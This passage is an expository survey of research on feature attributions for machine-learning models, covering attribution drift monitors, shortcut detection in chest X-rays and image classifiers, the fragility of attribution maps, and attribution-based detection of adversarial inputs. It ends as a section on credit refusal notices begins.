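Until labels arrive, an engineer can compute attributions for a model's predictions but not for its errors. Attributions for predictions are an imperfect guide to accuracy, because they can change while accuracy stays the same and can remain unchanged when a model goes from always right to always wrong. An engineer who receives an alarm needs to know which changes in the data affect attributions, and whether the attributions change early enough for anyone to act.

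### A classifier that compares two periods

Google's and Amazon's measures average each feature's attributions before comparing two periods, which discards the attributions' spread and how they vary together. Mougan and colleagues compare the full distributions instead. Their detector relies on the fact that no classifier can do better than guessing at telling apart two sets of cases from the same distribution.

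An analyst computes attributions for the new cases and for a set of reference cases. The reference cases come from the same source as the training data, but exclude the cases the model trained on, because a model may fit those unusually closely. Each case becomes a row of attributions, one per feature. The analyst labels reference rows 0 and new rows 1, trains a second classifier on half of the rows to predict the label, and tests it on the other half.

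The result is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new row a higher score than a randomly chosen reference row. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance, so the detector has found no drift, while an AUC of 1 means that it separates the new rows from the reference rows completely. If the classifier is a logistic regression, which bases its score on a weighted sum of the attributions, its weights indicate which features' attributions have changed.

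This method can catch changes that don't show up in averages. In the earlier example of a faulty debt ratio, the attribution flipped from +60 to −60 for every applicant while its mean absolute value stayed at 60. The detector would separate the two periods perfectly.

The AUC will rarely be exactly 0.5 even without drift, so the analyst also has to measure how much it varies between samples from the reference period. The AUC depends on the choice of predictive model and detector as well. In one of Mougan Navarro's tests on US income data, half of the new cases came from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 across 42 combinations of model and detector, so a threshold that suits one combination may not suit another.

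### Changed predictions imply changed attributions

Shapley values sum to a prediction minus the baseline prediction, so two cases with different predictions must differ in at least one attribution. Mougan and colleagues use this argument to show that a change in predictions always comes with a change in attributions. The argument also applies to whole populations, because each row of attributions adds up to its prediction minus a constant. The distribution of predictions therefore cannot change unless the distribution of the rows changes too. The argument requires the baseline to stay the same.

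Attributions can change even when the distribution of predictions does not, as Mougan and colleagues show with a model that adds two features. In the reference period, x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new period, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the attributions of x₁, measured against its old average of 0.5, move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5. Those of x₂ fall by the same amount. The outcome is still the sum of the two features, so the model is just as accurate. An engineer might still want to know about the change, because the two shifts may not continue to cancel out.

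Mougan and colleagues also tested a change that affects only the relationship between two features. They drew 50,000 pairs of independent, normally distributed features and trained a tree model to predict their product, Y = X₁ × X₂. They then drew another 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2 and compared the two samples using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

| What the test compared | p-value for feature 1 | p-value for feature 2 |
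|---|---|---|
| Input values | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Attributions | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

Each input on its own looked the same as before, but the attributions had clearly changed. As in the earlier multiplication example, each feature's attribution is half the product, so its average rises from 0 to 0.1 when the correlation rises to 0.2.

The average prediction also rises, from 0 to 0.2, so monitoring predictions could have detected this change too. In a related experiment, Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation in steps from 0 to 1 and measured how closely several signals followed it. The attribution detector's signal had a correlation of 0.99 with the increase, but a measure of the distance between the old and new predictions reached 0.97. A classifier that compared the inputs directly reached only 0.18. This may be because the classifier was a logistic regression, which uses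 a weighted sum of the inputs and so responds to a change in their averages but hardly to a change in their correlation alone. A more flexible classifier might have done much better.

The model had learned to predict the product of the two features, and the outcome was still that product, so none of this means that the model had become worse.

### Results on real data

In a test on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained models to predict people's incomes, then applied them to data with a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. Ethnicity was not one of the features. The table gives the correlation between each signal and that group's share of the data.

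| Signal | Logistic regression model | Boosted tree model |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on attributions | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Change in the ranking of features (NDCG) | 0.37 | 0.81 |

A simple test on the inputs, which needs no attributions, did as well as the attribution detector. Amazon's ranking measure did worst, partly because it stopped responding once newcomers made up 20% to 40% of the cases.

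The attribution detector provides information about the model that an input test cannot, because an input test gives the same result for every model. When the researchers replaced the predictive model with decision trees of only one or two levels, the new group barely affected the attributions, though it did affect those of more complex models. The detector also identifies the features involved. For a model trained on Californian data from 2014, it measured the smallest difference for Californian data from 2018 and the largest for data from Puerto Rico, mainly in the attributions for place of birth.

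These comparisons measured how well each signal tracked the size of a shift, not the loss of accuracy. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict a fall in performance.

### Linear models and changes in correlation

Mougan and colleagues argue that attributions reveal a change in the correlation between features even when the model is linear. But Taly and Sato warn that attribution drift in a linear model only reproduces the drift of each feature, so it misses a change in how features occur together. Both claims are right because the two groups use attribution methods that remove features in different ways.

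Take the model f = x₁ + x₂, where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With interventional removal, the attribution of x₁ is simply x₁, whose distribution does not depend on the correlation between the features. Conditional removal also uses what x₁ implies about x₂. If their correlation is ρ and both are normally distributed, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is ρx₁, and the model's outputs are

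v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = x₁ + ρx₁, v({2}) = x₂ + ρx₂, v({1, 2}) = x₁ + x₂

The Shapley formula then gives

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = x₁ + ½ρ(x₁ − x₂)

When ρ is 0, φ₁ is again x₁. When ρ rises to 0.5, the standard deviation of φ₁ grows from 1 to about 1.15, although neither input's own distribution has changed. Mougan and colleagues specify in the 2023 version of their paper that they used both a method for linear models that accounts for correlations and the version of TreeSHAP that approximates conditional removal.

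The conditional scores show the change only if the analyst re-estimates ρ from the new data. With the old value of 0, φ₁ would still equal x₁. But re-estimating ρ changes the population used to compute the attributions, and a monitor normally has to hold that population constant.

An analyst with interventional scores can find the change in other ways. Taly and Sato's warning applies to monitors that examine one feature at a time. The rows of interventional attributions still contain the correlation, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could detect the change from whole rows. The variance of the predictions also rises, from 2 to 3 in this example.

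### How a model can fail without attribution drift

A small example from Taly and Sato shows how badly an attribution monitor can miss a failure. The outcome is x₁ XOR x₂, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. The model ignores x₂ and returns x₁. With a baseline of (0, 0), its attributions are as follows.

| Period | x₁ | x₂ | Outcome | Prediction | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
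|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Live | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the training data x₂ is always 0, so the model is right every time. In live use x₂ is always 1, and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The predictions and attributions have the same distributions as before. An input monitor would detect the failure immediately, because x₂ has changed in every case.

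The relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so this is covariate shift. It affects a feature that was not useful for prediction in the training data. A lender that had served only one region would have a model that ignored region. It could face a similar shift if it expanded to another region where the same debts carried more risk.

Mougan and colleagues consider it an advantage that attributions do not respond to features the model doesn't use. When they shifted an irrelevant feature in one test, the input test raised a needless alarm while the attributions stayed the same. The same property leads to a much worse result in the XOR example, because attributions cannot distinguish a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome from one that the model wrongly ignores.

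The example can also produce a false alarm. If the live data consist only of the case (1, 0), the mean attribution of x₁ doubles from 0.5 to 1, but the model is still right every time.

Attributions also do not reveal a pure concept shift, as in the hospital example, because they do not depend on outcomes. With new labels, an analyst can train a second model and compare its attributions with the first model's. Mougan and colleagues did this for outcomes that changed from X₁² × X₂ to X₁ × X₂². Inputs, outcomes and predictions each had the same distribution as before, but the attributions differed because the two features had exchanged roles. An analyst with labels could also discover the problem by measuring the old model's error, so the attributions are mainly useful for showing which relationship has changed.

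Other monitors that work without labels share this weakness. Mougan and colleagues cite proofs that no method can reliably estimate a model's accuracy on new data unless it has labels or makes assumptions about the type of shift.

### Stable rankings and rising errors

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, examined what happens to attributions when a shift does harm predictions. They trained random forests and boosted trees on several datasets, then altered the test cases without retraining the models. In a mild setting they added normally distributed noise to the features. In a harsher one they multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and moved it up or down. They ranked the features by mean absolute TreeSHAP value before and after the alteration, and checked whether the top features and their order stayed the same.

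Zafar and colleagues' most striking result comes from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. When they added drift to age and race, a random forest's false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group, because the model also missed fewer of the people who did reoffend. TreeSHAP's top features stayed largely the same, and age was not among the top five before or after the drift.

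Zafar and colleagues do not specify which noise setting produced those error rates. In both settings they report for this model and dataset, the top ten features stayed the same, but the harsher noise changed their order. Their other results link rankings and accuracy more directly. The next table gives five of the random forest results. The AUC here measures how well the model itself separates the two outcomes, and the overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-three lists divided by the number that appear in either.

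| Dataset and noise | Model's AUC | Overlap of top three | Same position in top three | Combined alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending, mild | 0.870 → 0.870 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| German credit, mild | 0.757 → 0.757 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Synthetic data, mild | 0.947 → 0.846 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| COMPAS, harsh | 0.708 → 0.707 | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| Communities and crime, harsh | 0.902 → 0.811 | 20% | 0% | Yes |

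On the synthetic data, the model's AUC fell by 0.10 while the top features stayed the same. On COMPAS, their order changed with almost no loss of AUC. The last row is the only one where a large change in the ranking accompanied a large loss of AUC.

Zafar and colleagues say the stability comes from TreeSHAP's focus on individual cases, but their choice of summary may matter more. Like Amazon's measure, a list of top features misses changes in the size of attributions that don't alter their order. The rise in false positives on COMPAS means the model gave many of the same people higher scores. If the baseline stayed the same, the sum of each person's attributions must have risen by as much as their score. Mougan and colleagues' detector might therefore have found a shift that the top-feature lists missed, but Zafar and colleagues did not test it.

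Zafar and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm if any one of several signals changes: the TreeSHAP rankings, a simple decision tree that imitates the model, a test for drift in the inputs, and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. It raised an alarm in all 22 of their tests, including those where the model's AUC held steady. Every test contained drift, so there was no stable period in which to count false alarms, and a monitor that raised an alarm every day would have achieved the same result. They acknowledge that their approach could cause alert fatigue and that it needs to be tested without drift.

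### Comparing groups instead of periods

Mougan Navarro adapts the attribution detector to test whether a model treats two groups of people alike. The classifier is trained to predict a person's group from the attributions of that person's prediction, instead of distinguishing old cases from new ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference between the groups' attributions, which Mougan Navarro calls equal treatment.

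This is a stricter standard than demographic parity, which requires only that the groups receive the same distribution of predictions. Suppose one group of loan applicants has low incomes and low debts, while another has high incomes and high debts. Their scores could have the same average and spread, but a classifier could easily tell the groups apart by their attributions for income and debt. Equal attributions guarantee equal predictions because the attributions sum to the prediction.

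The standard is also open to dispute. If two groups have different incomes, any model that uses income the way the loan score does will fail the test, even though it applies the same formula to everyone. The test also doesn't use outcomes, so it cannot measure a gap in false positive rates like the one in COMPAS. If two groups have the same attributions and scores but repay their loans at different rates, the model's errors will fall more heavily on one of them.

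### Does the alarm come early enough?

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured how far ahead of a failure the attributions change. Their models classify graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The edges are the features, and a separate neural network scores how important each one is to the prediction. The system uses a method called conformal prediction to give each graph a set of possible classes, which should contain the true class 90% of the time. A failure occurs when the true class is missing too often. The lead is the number of time steps from the alarm, which signals a change in attributions, to the failure. A negative lead means that the alarm came after the failure.

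Attribution drift is harder to measure on graphs because edges, unlike the columns of a table, have no fixed identity. Renumbering the nodes changed a simple measure of drift by 0.69, although the graphs themselves were the same. Szandala and Raczkowski solved this by grouping edges according to how many connections the nodes at each end have, which reduced the change to zero.

Edges can also disappear, and a missing edge loses its importance score whether or not the model relied on it. Dividing a group's total importance by its current number of edges corrects for this. But for their main signal, the researchers divided by the number of edges in the reference period, so that it would also reflect the loss of important edges. When nodes disappeared, this choice increased the median lead from 6.5 to 13 steps. Part of the warning therefore came from the change in the graph rather than from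 a change in how the model used the remaining edges.

Szandala and Raczkowski expected an early alarm only when a model can rely on other evidence after one pattern fades. Suppose that either of two patterns, A or B, is enough to identify a class, and A fades first. The model's predictions remain correct while B is intact, but importance moves from A to B, so an alarm can come before B fades too. They recorded their expectations before running each type of change 30 times on synthetic graphs.

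| Change to the graphs | Prediction | Main signal: median lead | With a second signal: median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's edges become rarer | Early alarm | +9 | +14.5 |
| A's nodes disappear | Early alarm | +13 | +13 |
| A's nodes disappear and irrelevant edges appear | Early alarm | +8 | +8 |
| A's edges take a detour through other nodes | Early alarm | −14 | +8.5 |
| A and B collapse together | No lead | −1 | 0 |
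| Only irrelevant edges appear | No alarm | No alarm in 30 runs | 1 false alarm in 10 new runs |
| Edges become denser everywhere | Failure without an alarm | No alarm in 30 runs | Alarm in 29 of 30 runs |

The prediction for the detour was wrong because the new edges fell into the same group as the ones they replaced, so the group's total importance barely changed until after the failure. The researchers added a second signal that tracks how importance is divided among the groups, and the combined monitor gave a lead of 8.5 steps. They added it after seeing the failure, so they do not count this result as a confirmation.

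The models differed widely, which the medians don't show. Of the 30 models, 18 still classified graphs accurately when the researchers deleted pattern A. For these 18, the median lead was 29 steps when A's nodes disappeared, and the alarm came early in every run. For the other 12, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps too late. An organisation could run this deletion test before deployment, but it would need labelled data and would have to know which pattern was going to fade.

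When edges became denser everywhere, the 90% guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the main signal never raised an alarm. The extra edges harmed the predictions without reducing the importance of the edges that had mattered before. These importance scores do not sum to the prediction, so the argument that changed predictions imply changed attributions does not apply here.

A structural monitor, which ignored the model and tracked only the number of connections per node, detected this failure in every run. Szandala and Raczkowski compared the two monitors at thresholds that produced no false alarms on harmless changes. Across all the harmful changes except the increase in density, the structural monitor had a median lead of 8 steps, against 3 for the main attribution signal. At their default threshold, however, the structural monitor raised false alarms on 87% of the harmless changes, while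 the attribution signal raised none. They recommend treating the two as complements.

They also tested the method on a network of Bitcoin transactions, some of them illicit. They first removed well-connected neighbours of each transaction, and later gave illicit transactions the features of lawful ones. The main signal raised an alarm in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before errors increased, and raised no false alarms in 15 stable runs. Two structural monitors gave slightly more warning but raised false alarms in two and three of the stable runs. The researchers chose the delay between the two stages, so the 27 steps are weak evidence of how much warning the method would give of real fraud.

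The same data include a real disruption, the shutdown of a darknet market. Afterwards, the prediction sets contained the true class for only 8% of illicit transactions, compared with 93% of all transactions. None of the attribution signals raised an alarm in any of the 15 runs, and neither did a monitor of the model's predicted classes. The shutdown was abrupt, so there was no period when the model relied on a backup and an alarm could have come early. The data contained no natural gradual decline on which to test the method.

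## What can attributions show about a model's robustness?

Monitoring for attribution drift can't expose a fault that a model has had since training, because the fault is already present in the reference period. For example, the model may always have relied on a cue that is unreliable elsewhere, such as the lettering that one hospital puts on its X-rays. A robust model's predictions remain reliable when such irrelevant parts of the input change. Engineers use attributions to search for unreliable cues and to flag individual inputs that someone may have manipulated. A tiny change to an input can alter its attributions even when the prediction stays the same, which makes both uses harder.

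A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that accompanies the outcome in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that accuracy on a test set may not expose a shortcut, because test data often contain the same correlations as the training data.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

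Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that appeared to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 from one US hospital. The networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the collections to predict the label. They did well on held-out images from these collections, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

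DeGrave and colleagues then computed pixel attributions with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, image edges, the shoulder region and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the two collections.

To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much as the marker swap did, and only about four raised the negative image's log odds as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image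 to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, more than almost all of the random patches did.

These figures are for individual images, so they show that a marker can sway the model strongly but not how often it does. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports that the team expected shortcuts even before looking at attributions, because so little training data existed for the new disease. Attributions helped identify which shortcuts the networks used. A test at another hospital can't identify them, and it may miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both the original and the Spanish data.

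### Question words that a model ignores

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to a network that answered questions about images. The baseline was the same image with an empty question, so the attributions measured only the effect of the words. For the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. It still answered "very" when the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical".

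Across the dataset, generic words often had the highest attributions, while informative nouns often had very low ones. When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. Much of that accuracy did not depend on the question, since the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all. In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that consistently had a low attribution. The network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

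The most informative test added a meaningless phrase to the front of each question. Some phrases used generic words that the network relied on, and others used words with low attributions as a control.

| Phrase added | Words with high attributions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | Yes | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | Yes | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | Yes | 31.7% |
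| "tell me" | No | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | No | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | No | 49.8% |

Combining the three high-attribution phrases into one attack reduced accuracy to 19%, while combining the three control phrases reduced it only to 46.9%. The control shows that any odd phrase does some harm, and about a third of the damage might have happened without using the attributions.

The researchers found a similar weakness in a model that answered questions about tables. When asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, the model chose the operation "first", which picks the top row. The answer was right only because the table listed countries in order of rank. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on altered versions of the tables, and adding meaningless phrases reduced it to 3.3%. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

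### Cues that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew what kind of fault to look for, and the markers were visible in the images they examined. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions help an engineer who doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. They planted cues in training images of hands, knees and dogs. In one case, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate age groups from the images.

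They first confirmed that the network relied on the tag by adding it to images that the network had placed in other age groups. They counted a model as reliant if this moved more than 85% of the images to the pre-puberty group, and as normal if none of the planted cues moved more than 10%. They then measured how visually similar the attribution maps were. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. The ranges below cover four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

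| Model and images | Compared with | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model, images with the tag | Ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Normal model, images with the tag | Ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.61 |
| Reliant model, images without the tag | Normal model's maps of the same images | 0.35–0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, which helps someone who already suspects the tag. But the second row shows that they also highlight it, though less, when the model doesn't rely on it. For the dog pictures, one method matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relies on the tag (0.71).

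The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the two models' maps differed. The engineer still couldn't tell why, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. In practice, the engineer also wouldn't have a normal model for comparison. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even if the examiner knew about it.

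Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Those who saw attributions gave the flawed model a median score of 3 out of 5, with or without the warning, while those who saw only its predictions gave it 4. Attributions may have made people a little more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group to reject it had been warned and used another technique, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance.

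*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. A later experiment illustrates why a cue is so hard to detect when it is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images, and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The attribution map of one such mistake highlighted mainly the sheep. The researchers found the patch only by tracing the prediction back to the training images, and the regions within them, that had influenced it.

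### Highlighted because it stands out

In the best-known success of this kind, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported that a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark, after attribution maps highlighted it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps highlight a watermark because the network learned to use it. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs, with a translucent watermark on some. The table gives each network's AUC on three kinds of test data.

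| Watermark in training data | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally on both | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row learned the watermark as a shortcut, and their performance fell sharply when it stopped being informative. Their attributions hardly differed from those of the networks in the second row. With all five attribution methods, and however the network had been trained, pixels in the watermarked area had about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was not. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two kinds of network, whether the watermark had been informative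 in training explained at most 3% of the variation.

A high score for the watermark sometimes described the network accurately. The networks in the third row lost some accuracy when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks did affect their outputs. Those in the second row may have used the watermark to correct for its effect on the pixels underneath. Neither behavior is a shortcut, but the maps look much the same as they would for one.

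How pixels are stored as numbers also affected the attributions. When Clark and colleagues reversed the scale, so that dark pixels had high values, the networks performed as well as before, but three of the five methods mostly gave the watermark less importance. The baseline is a likely reason. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's value, so a bright watermark stored as numbers near zero gets almost no credit.

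Clark and colleagues used one type of network and default settings. They also took the absolute values of the scores, so they did not test whether the scores' direction, towards "dog" or "cat", would have exposed the shortcut. Their result still weakens the horse example as evidence, because the watermark might have been highlighted anyway.

Comparing attributions across several models is one way to control for features that simply stand out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) divides images into regions and ranks them by their typical attribution across a test set. It does this for the model under examination, a second model trained on balanced data, and a third that predicts a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. If the first model's ranking resembles the third's in ways that the second's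 cannot account for, the first model may be using the attribute as a shortcut.

In one test, Achara and colleagues trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs from 10,000 chest X-rays. In all but 50 of the images, the patient's sex predicted whether they had the condition. After accounting for the balanced model, the correlation between the rankings was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the images. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation moved towards zero. The method can work for cues that people can't see, but the examiner has to name the attribute and have labels for it. With those labels, the examiner can also measure accuracy for each group directly, so attributions mainly add the location of the cue. Achara and colleagues reduced the gaps in accuracy between groups by weakening the regions they had identified.

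Other recent methods handle cues that appear in different places. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) sums attributions over meaningful parts of the image and reports shortcuts that barely affected accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps with similar patterns to search for unknown shortcuts, then alters the regions highlighted in those maps to test whether the model's performance changes.

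### Small changes that move attributions

The earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two features shows how unstable attributions can be. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1.00, 1.01), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. For (1.01, 1.00), the prediction is still 1, but all the credit goes to x₂. Shapley values split the credit equally in both cases.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured this effect on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They changed each pixel at random by a fixed amount too small for viewers to notice. For all three attribution methods they tried, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The overall shape of the maps survived this random noise fairly well, so the noise is less of a concern when looking at broad regions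 than at single pixels.

Deliberate changes altered the attribution maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the small change to an image that would alter its map most while keeping the predicted class the same. In one picture of a truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods, but it was still vulnerable.

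This happens because a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the model's matrix of second derivatives. H is zero in a linear model, so the gradient is the same everywhere, but in a deep network H can be large, and thousands of tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore blamed the network, since each map correctly described the network's sensitivity at its own input. Shapley values did not jump in the example of the smaller feature, which suggests that the attribution method matters too.

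Later researchers continued this argument. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual stability tests largely ignore changes in the model's output, and so measure the network's weaknesses more than the attribution method's. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses random noise and also searches for the worst small change, then checks that the prediction has stayed the same. Sarpong and Commey consider gradient-based attributions inherently fragile. They list as an open problem how to guarantee that no small change can alter an attribution map by more than a set amount.

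A single striking attribution map is weak evidence about whether a model relies on a shortcut. Averaging over many images reduces the effect of random noise, but it does not protect against someone who deliberately alters inputs to hide what the model relies on.

### When a suspicious attribution counts as a finding

An attribution can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, but an engineer has to confirm it by changing inputs. The test should alter only the suspected cue and measure whether the output moves towards the class that the cue accompanied in training. It also needs a control change of similar size, such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches or Mudrakarta and colleagues' neutral phrases, because models can react to any odd change. The test should cover many inputs, since the result from a single map or swap may be a fluke.

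Suppose an engineer suspects that a model relies on the tag in hand X-rays. Adding the tag to 200 images of older children changes the model's prediction to pre-puberty for 180 of them (90%), while adding a random patch of the same size does so for 6 (3%). This is strong evidence that the model relies on the tag. If the tag also changed only 6 predictions, the engineer should drop the suspicion, even if the attribution map looked alarming. Adebayo and colleagues add that the attributions used to form such a suspicion should come from images that contain the cue, and should explain the score for the class linked to it.

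The engineer must also judge whether the link between the cue and the outcome will hold where the model will be deployed. Clark and colleagues point out that a model can safely use a cue that doesn't cause the outcome if both have a stable common cause, such as a gene that causes both a disease and a visible change in a scan. The engineer can answer part of this question by testing the model on data in which the link is broken. For example, when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs, the AUC of the networks that relied on it fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Someone who knows the field needs to judge whether such a change is likely in practice.

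### Flagging manipulated inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. A person may see no difference between the altered image and the original, but their attributions often differ. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect adversarial examples. It scores each pixel by feature ablation, setting the pixel to zero and measuring the change in the predicted class's probability.

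The detector then measures the spread of these scores by their interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, if the middle half of an image's scores lies between −0.001 and 0.001, the range is 0.002. Adversarial images tend to have a wider spread, so the detector flags any image whose range exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks push an image into an unstable region near the boundary between two classes, where single pixels have more effect. The detector therefore relies on the same instability that makes attributions hard to interpret.

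An attacker can get around the simple version by changing the image further, until the model is confident in the wrong class. Yang and colleagues therefore also computed attributions for neurons in the network's middle layers, where signs of the conflict remain. They combined the spreads from all these neurons using a logistic regression, which they trained on 1,000 manipulated and 1,000 ordinary images and tested on as many new ones. The table gives results for one strong attack on small photographs from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

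| Dataset and network | AUC | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% |

Despite a high AUC of 0.958, the detector caught only 7% of the manipulated images when limited to false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary ones. In a stream of 10,000 images with 10 manipulated ones, that setting would produce about 100 false alarms and have a roughly even chance of missing all ten attacks. Even the best detection rate in the table would mean catching eight or nine of the ten, along with about 100 false alarms.

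The attack in the table was designed only to fool the classifier. Ghorbani and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who knew about the detector could also try to make the attributions look ordinary. Harmless inputs can also have odd attributions. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained without watermarks gave a watermark the most importance, so a new camera or logo might set off an alarm.

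*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) extends the idea from images to network traffic from connected devices. The researchers train a detector on the SHAP values of clean traffic and of traffic altered by three standard attacks, and they also compare how the ranking of features shifts. They test the detector against another model trained on only one of those attacks, which may put that model at a disadvantage on the other two.

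*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead offers a mathematical guarantee for classifiers that take a vote among many predictions, each based on a random group of features. Suppose 60 of 100 groups of words vote "spam" and 40 vote "not spam". An attacker who changes one word has to switch at least 11 votes to reverse the result, and only groups that contain that word can switch. The word therefore has to play a large part in the new result, which tends to give it a high attribution. The researchers use this reasoning to calculate the minimum number of altered features that will appear among the top attributions whenever an attacker changes the label by altering up to a set number of features. The guarantee helps an investigator find what an attacker changed, but it doesn't show whether an attack took place, because every prediction has top attributions.

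## How does an attribution become the reason given to a person refused credit?

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give that person an adverse action notice stating its main reasons. If a model made the decision, the lender can derive the reasons from feature attributions. It chooses a baseline, computes the attributions, groups related features, ranks those that counted against the applicant, and translates the top few into standard phrases. EU law requires a somewhat different explanation, and attributions provide only part of it.

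### The baseline can change the main reason

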